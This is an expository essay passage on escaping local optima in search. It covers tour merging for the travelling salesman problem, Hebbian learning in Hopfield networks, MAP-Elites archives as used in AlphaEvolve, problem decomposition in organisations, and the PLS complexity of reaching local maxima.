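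Lin-Kernighan, named after Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan, is a leading climbing method for the travelling salesman problem. It improves a tour by replacing a few links between cities at a time. Chained Lin-Kernighan jolts the tour once it reaches a local optimum, then climbs again. *popmusic for the travelling salesman problem* cites it as an example of getting better tours by disturbing a local optimum. A typical jolt replaces four links, which leaves 996 in place in a tour of 1,000 cities, so the next climb starts from a tour that is already good.

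In the late 1990s, researchers gave this method 100 runs of 100 seconds each on 17 standard problems with between 1,000 and 2,000 cities. It found the shortest tour for more than three-quarters of these problems. But keeping only the best tour wastes information, because a tour that is slightly too long overall may contain the best route through one region.

### Merging good tours

William Cook and Paul Seymour use that information in *Tour Merging via Branch-Decomposition* (2003). Their method collects several good tours, pools all their links, and looks for the shortest tour that uses only those links.

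One of the problems that the 100 separate runs had failed to solve has 1,577 cities, with about 1.24 million possible links between them. In another test, 25 runs of ten seconds each produced tours that together used only 2,391 different links. A program then took about eight minutes to find the shortest tour that used only those links, which was also the shortest possible tour overall. The whole procedure took about 12 minutes, whereas the 100 separate runs had taken nearly three hours without finding that tour.

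The improvement also appeared on five smaller problems. Researchers ran the procedure ten times on each, merging 25 tours every time. The best of the 25 tours was optimal in one of the 50 trials, while the merged tour was optimal in 37. On average, the merged tours were 0.004 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

Even with so few links, listing every tour in the pool would take far too long, so Cook and Seymour divide the network of links into pieces that meet at only a few cities. Their program records, for each piece, the best way to complete every possible pattern of connections at those cities, and then joins the pieces. The work grows exponentially with the number of cities where pieces meet, but far more slowly with the total number of cities. The method therefore depends on the network being nearly decomposable, and pooling good tours helps make it so.

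*A Solution Merging Heuristic for the Steiner Problem in Graphs* (2015) applies the same idea to finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its method can discard some solutions if the pool becomes too tangled to divide into pieces.

### Networks that learn from their own local maxima

A searcher can also learn from local maxima without storing them. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, study a network of units, each of which is either +1 or −1. Every pair of units has a link with a weight. A positive weight means that the pair does better if the units match, and a negative weight means that it does better if they differ. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, the network's score is

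the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs.

The network starts in a random state and changes one unit at a time, accepting only changes that raise the score, until it reaches a local maximum. It then adds a small amount, δsᵢsⱼ, to each weight and repeats the procedure thousands of times, each time from a new random state. This weight update is Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between units that match and weakens links between units that don't.

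If two distant units match in 55 of the first 100 local maxima and differ in the other 45, the weight between them rises by 10δ. That makes them a little more likely to match in the next climb, which raises the weight further. The network learns which pairs tend to go together and can end up in a state that satisfies all these tendencies at once, even if it has never visited that state before. Eventually it reaches the same state from every starting point. Watson and colleagues judge that state by the original weights, because a high score under the altered weights would not show that it is a good solution to the original problem.

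In Watson and colleagues' first test, 100 units formed a ring in which every pair did better by matching, and nearby pairs had the strongest links. Ordinary climbs ended with the ring broken into patches of +1s and −1s. With a suitable learning rate, the patches grew over 5,000 climbs until the whole ring matched, which is the global maximum. When they doubled the learning rate, the network settled too early on a state with two patches.

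A second test used 20 modules of five units each, with strong links inside the modules and weaker ones between them. If the links between modules are very weak, the network has 2²⁰ (about a million) local maxima, only two of which are global. Ordinary climbing from random starts would reach one of those two about once in 500,000 attempts. Learning helped most when the links between modules were weak but not negligible. When the modules were almost separate, the local maxima contained very little information about how the modules should fit together, and the learning network was nearly as slow as an ordinary one.

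*Optimisation in 'Self-modelling' Complex Adaptive Systems* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2011) describes this as a simple mechanism that finds better states more reliably and more quickly. *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zarco and Froese, 2018) extends it to networks whose units vary continuously.

The method works partly because better local maxima tend to attract more climbs in networks like these, so the network learns more from them. In the *E. coli* gene, too, most climbs ended on high peaks. If poor maxima attracted most of the climbs, learning would make them even harder to avoid.

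### Keeping the best solution of each kind

A search that always prefers the best solution so far may throw away one that would have led to something better. MAP-Elites, a method Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, avoids this by keeping an archive. The designer chooses a few features that distinguish kinds of solution and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with its combination of features. The program picks a stored solution, varies it, and puts the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

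A solution therefore competes only with others of its kind. In Elster's protein example, natural selection never reaches form C because it rejects the worse intermediate form B. An archive with a separate cell for B would keep it, and a later variation could turn it into C. The program thus carries out an indirect strategy without predicting that it will lead to something better.

In 2015, Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and Danesh Tarapore used the method to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk. They classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and about 40 million simulated trials filled roughly 13,000 of them. When the real robot lost the use of a leg, it tried promising gaits from the archive and in less than two minutes found one that worked. On an undamaged robot, most of the stored gaits were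 slower than the best one, but some suited the damaged robot better.

Google DeepMind used a similar archive in AlphaEvolve, its May 2025 system for writing and improving computer programs. A language model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to them. Another program tests the results, and the system stores the good ones in an archive that combines MAP-Elites with several separate populations. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

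Google DeepMind also tested a version that always gave the language model the original program instead of earlier results. This version did much worse on both kinds of problem tested, which shows that building on earlier solutions helps. But the test didn't separate the benefit of keeping many kinds of program from the benefit of keeping good ones.

TTT-Discover, released in January 2026, keeps earlier solutions and trains the language model on its own attempts during the search, much as Watson's network changes its weights. In the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where a lower number is better, it improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

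### When good solutions resemble each other

Merging helps only if good solutions have parts in common. The 25 tours through 1,577 cities contained 25 × 1,577 = 39,425 links in total, but only 2,391 different ones. Each different link therefore appeared in about 16 of the 25 tours on average. Two random tours would share only about two links.

In 1994, Kenneth Boese, Andrew Kahng and Sudhakar Muddu compared thousands of locally optimal tours for the travelling salesman problem and found that shorter tours shared more links with each other and with the best tour they knew. They called this pattern a "big valley" because the goal is to minimise length. For a maximiser, it would be a large mountain with many small peaks that get higher towards the middle. On such a landscape, each local maximum gives some information about where to find a better one.

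In 2011, Doug Hains, Darrell Whitley and Adele Howe found that the pattern breaks down among the very best tours, which can form several separate clusters. A search that reaches a cluster that lacks the best tour may need a large change to its current tour to leave.

A small example shows how combination can fail. Take six switches in two groups of three. Each group scores 3 points if all its switches are on, 2 if none are, 1 if one is, and 0 if two are. A climber that flips one switch at a time has four local maxima:

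| Left group | Right group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All off | All off | 4 |
| All on | All off | 5 |
| All off | All on | 5 |
| All on | All on | 6 |

A searcher who has found the two options worth 5 can take the "on" group from each and reach the global maximum of 6.

Suppose two of the totals change. The groups now clash when all six switches are on, so that option is worth 0, and the option with only the middle switch of each group on is worth 6. The options worth 4 and 5 are still local maxima, but combining the "on" groups now gives 0, and climbing from there leads back to 5. The best option contains neither an "on" group nor an "off" group, so no exchange of groups among these maxima can produce it.

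Pooling single switches doesn't help either. The two options worth 5 differ at every switch, so the pool allows all 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which is the whole original search space. A learning network would do even worse. In the three maxima it learns from, switches in the same group always match, so it would strengthen links that make the best option harder to reach.

Solutions can also be too similar. In one test on a problem with 4,461 cities, merging 25 tours from independent runs found the shortest tour in all ten trials, but a trial took about a day on average. When all the runs in a trial began from the same fairly good tour, the resulting tours contained fewer different links between cities, and a trial took about 47 minutes. The merged tours were 0.074 per cent too long because the tours they were built from lacked some of the shortest tour's links.

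### What it costs to split a problem

When local maxima have reusable parts, a searcher still has to know where one part ends and another begins. Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*, study what happens when an organisation divides a problem among separate searchers. In one of their examples, a problem has three elements, each of which can be 0 or 1:

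| Second and third elements | Value if the first is 0 | Value if the first is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Different | −2 | −3 |

Suppose one department controls the first element and another controls the second and third together. They can reach the global maximum of 4 from any starting point. The second department will set both its elements to 1 whatever the first does, and the first then does best to choose 1 as well.

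When three departments control one element each, the organisation can get stuck at a value of 2, where the first element is 1 and the others are 0. Changing either of the others alone lowers the value to −3. If the organisation always makes the best single change, it ends at 2 from two of the eight starting points and at 4 from the other six. The finer division simplifies each department's search, but it removes the move that would have reached the best result.

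Marengo and colleagues also prove that an organisation willing to accept any of the best few solutions never needs larger parts than one that insists on the best, and can often use smaller ones. In this example, an organisation that will accept 2 can safely give each element to a different department. Lowering the standard therefore lets an organisation divide its work further, an advantage of satisficing that Simon's model of a single chooser doesn't include.

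They then simulated searchers on problems with 12 elements. Some problems consisted of three independent blocks of four elements. Each block has 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, so there are 48 to examine block by block, compared with 2¹² = 4,096 for the whole problem. Searchers who used the correct blocks quickly reached the global maximum. Those who used smaller blocks often got stuck. Searchers with blocks of six could also get stuck, because their blocks split one of the real ones. Those who varied all 12 elements together improved slowly but could eventually reach the global maximum.

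Competition sometimes eliminated the searchers that could find the best solution. Marengo and colleagues regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of better ones. On problems that could be divided, searchers with the correct blocks came to dominate. On indivisible problems, only those that searched all 12 elements together were sure to find the global maximum, given enough time, but faster searchers, which tended to get stuck on local maxima, drove them out first.

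The searcher seldom knows the correct blocks. Marengo and colleagues state that finding the smallest suitable division into blocks is harder than solving the problem. They also prove that any problem has a description that lets a searcher solve it one element at a time. But the description in their proof is each solution's rank from worst to best, so whoever writes it must already know the answer.

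Hovhannisian (2004), in *Modeling Directed Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, adds that separating parts can discard helpful interactions as well as harmful ones. The best version of a highly interdependent design may be better than the best version of a modular one, even if the interdependent design is worse on average. Hovhannisian instead proposes leaving the problem whole, comparing more neighbours before each move and looking several moves ahead. A searcher who could look ahead without limit would reach the global maximum, and Hovhannisian argues that a more limited searcher sometimes can too. The limited searcher again has to predict, but only a short distance ahead.

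### When even a local maximum is out of reach

The lower process has needed little computation so far, but some climbs are extremely long. In 1988, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the problem class PLS (polynomial local search). For a problem in this class, a computer can quickly find a starting option, calculate its value, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. Each step is therefore quick, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

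Three switches are enough to show how this can happen. Give the eight settings values from 0 to 7 in this order:

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |

Each setting differs from the next by one switch. The only local maximum is 100, but a climber that always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight settings on the way there from 000. With 30 switches ordered the same way, it would take more than a billion steps. A climber that takes the largest improvement goes from 000 to 100 in one step, so a better rule solves the problem here.

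In other cases, no rule for choosing the next uphill step is enough to reach a local maximum quickly. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Kaznatcheev studied the NK model, in which an organism has N genes and the contribution of each depends on K others. He proved that even with K = 2, there are landscapes where every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. He also proved that finding a local maximum on such landscapes is PLS-complete, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in PLS, and most theorists doubt that one exists. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local maximum on all these landscapes, even if it sometimes goes downhill.

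In 2019, Kaznatcheev argued that this is a basic limit on evolution. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for testing the idea and connects it with Richard Lenski's experiment on *E. coli*, in which the bacteria were still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations in the same environment. One possible explanation is that a population can keep climbing for an extremely long time without reaching a peak, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler ones, such as a long wait for rare mutations.

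The number of steps needed to climb to a local maximum depends on how the features interact. In *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) studied features that each have two forms and interact in pairs. If the interactions form a branching pattern with no loops, the length of any climb grows at most as the square of the number of features. But even quite simple patterns with loops can allow exponentially long climbs.

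A searcher can reply that it doesn't need an exact local maximum. Suppose it accepts only changes that improve the value by at least 1 per cent. Raising the value from 1 to a billion then takes at most

ln(1,000,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,083 steps.

A limit like this exists whatever the shape of the landscape, as long as the values are positive and don't span too wide a range. When the searcher stops, no neighbour is as much as 1 per cent better, but the searcher may still be far from the top. A path of 1,000 improvements of half a per cent each would multiply the value by about 147, and this searcher wouldn't take the first step. Kaznatcheev found a similar limit on evolution. On hard landscapes, a population can reach a point where the remaining improvements are fairly small, but it can't quickly reach one where they are negligible.

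For a higher-level search, nearly maximal options may be good enough. In the tour-merging tests, each run stopped when its time was up, whether or not it had reached a local optimum. Stopping too soon, however, made the results worse. On the five smaller problems, merging 25 tours from 2.5-second runs gave results 0.004 per cent above the optimum on average. One-second runs gave results 0.017 per cent above it and took more time overall, because the poorer tours shared fewer links and were harder to merge.

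### Whether the higher search is also local

Iterated local search is hill-climbing at a second level, where the searcher compares local maxima instead of individual points. Suppose a landscape has peaks of height 5, 9, 4 and 12, in that order, and a jolt can carry the searcher only to a neighbouring peak. A searcher that keeps the better of two peaks will move from the 5 to the 9 and stay there. To reach the 12, it would need larger jolts or a third level of search that could accept the 4 temporarily.

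Each extra level multiplies the work. If a climb takes 100 steps and each search at a higher level examines 100 results from the level below, a search takes 10,000 steps at the second level and a million at the third. Under bounded optimality, another level is worthwhile if the whole program gets better results with it on a particular machine.

The higher level has fewer options to consider. The landscape of the *E. coli* gene had 135,178 variants but only 514 peaks, so a searcher who had found all the peaks could easily compare them. The network with 20 modules has 2¹⁰⁰ states but only about a million local maxima when its modules are nearly separate. The number of maxima would still grow exponentially as modules were added.

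Tour merging differs because its higher-level search finds the global maximum among the tours that the pool allows. It can miss the best tour overall only if the pool lacks a link that tour needs. For the 1,577-city problem, researchers knew that no such link was missing because their tour's length equalled the lower bound of 22,249 units. For the 85,900-point problem, the best tour in 1999 was 0.16 per cent above the known lower bound. Tamaki (2003) reports in *Alternating cycles contribution* that another merging method found a better tour in 2002. No tour was proved shortest until 2006.

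These methods weaken Elster's contrast between a process that climbs blindly and an agent that looks ahead. A searcher can use memory, comparison and recombination to cross a valley without forecasting what is on the other side. But while a computer can save its best solution before trying a worse one, and Pollock's agent can work through a worse plan in thought, someone who leaves a career to try another may not be able to go back. That person can still learn from the local maxima that other people have reached in similar enough circumstances.
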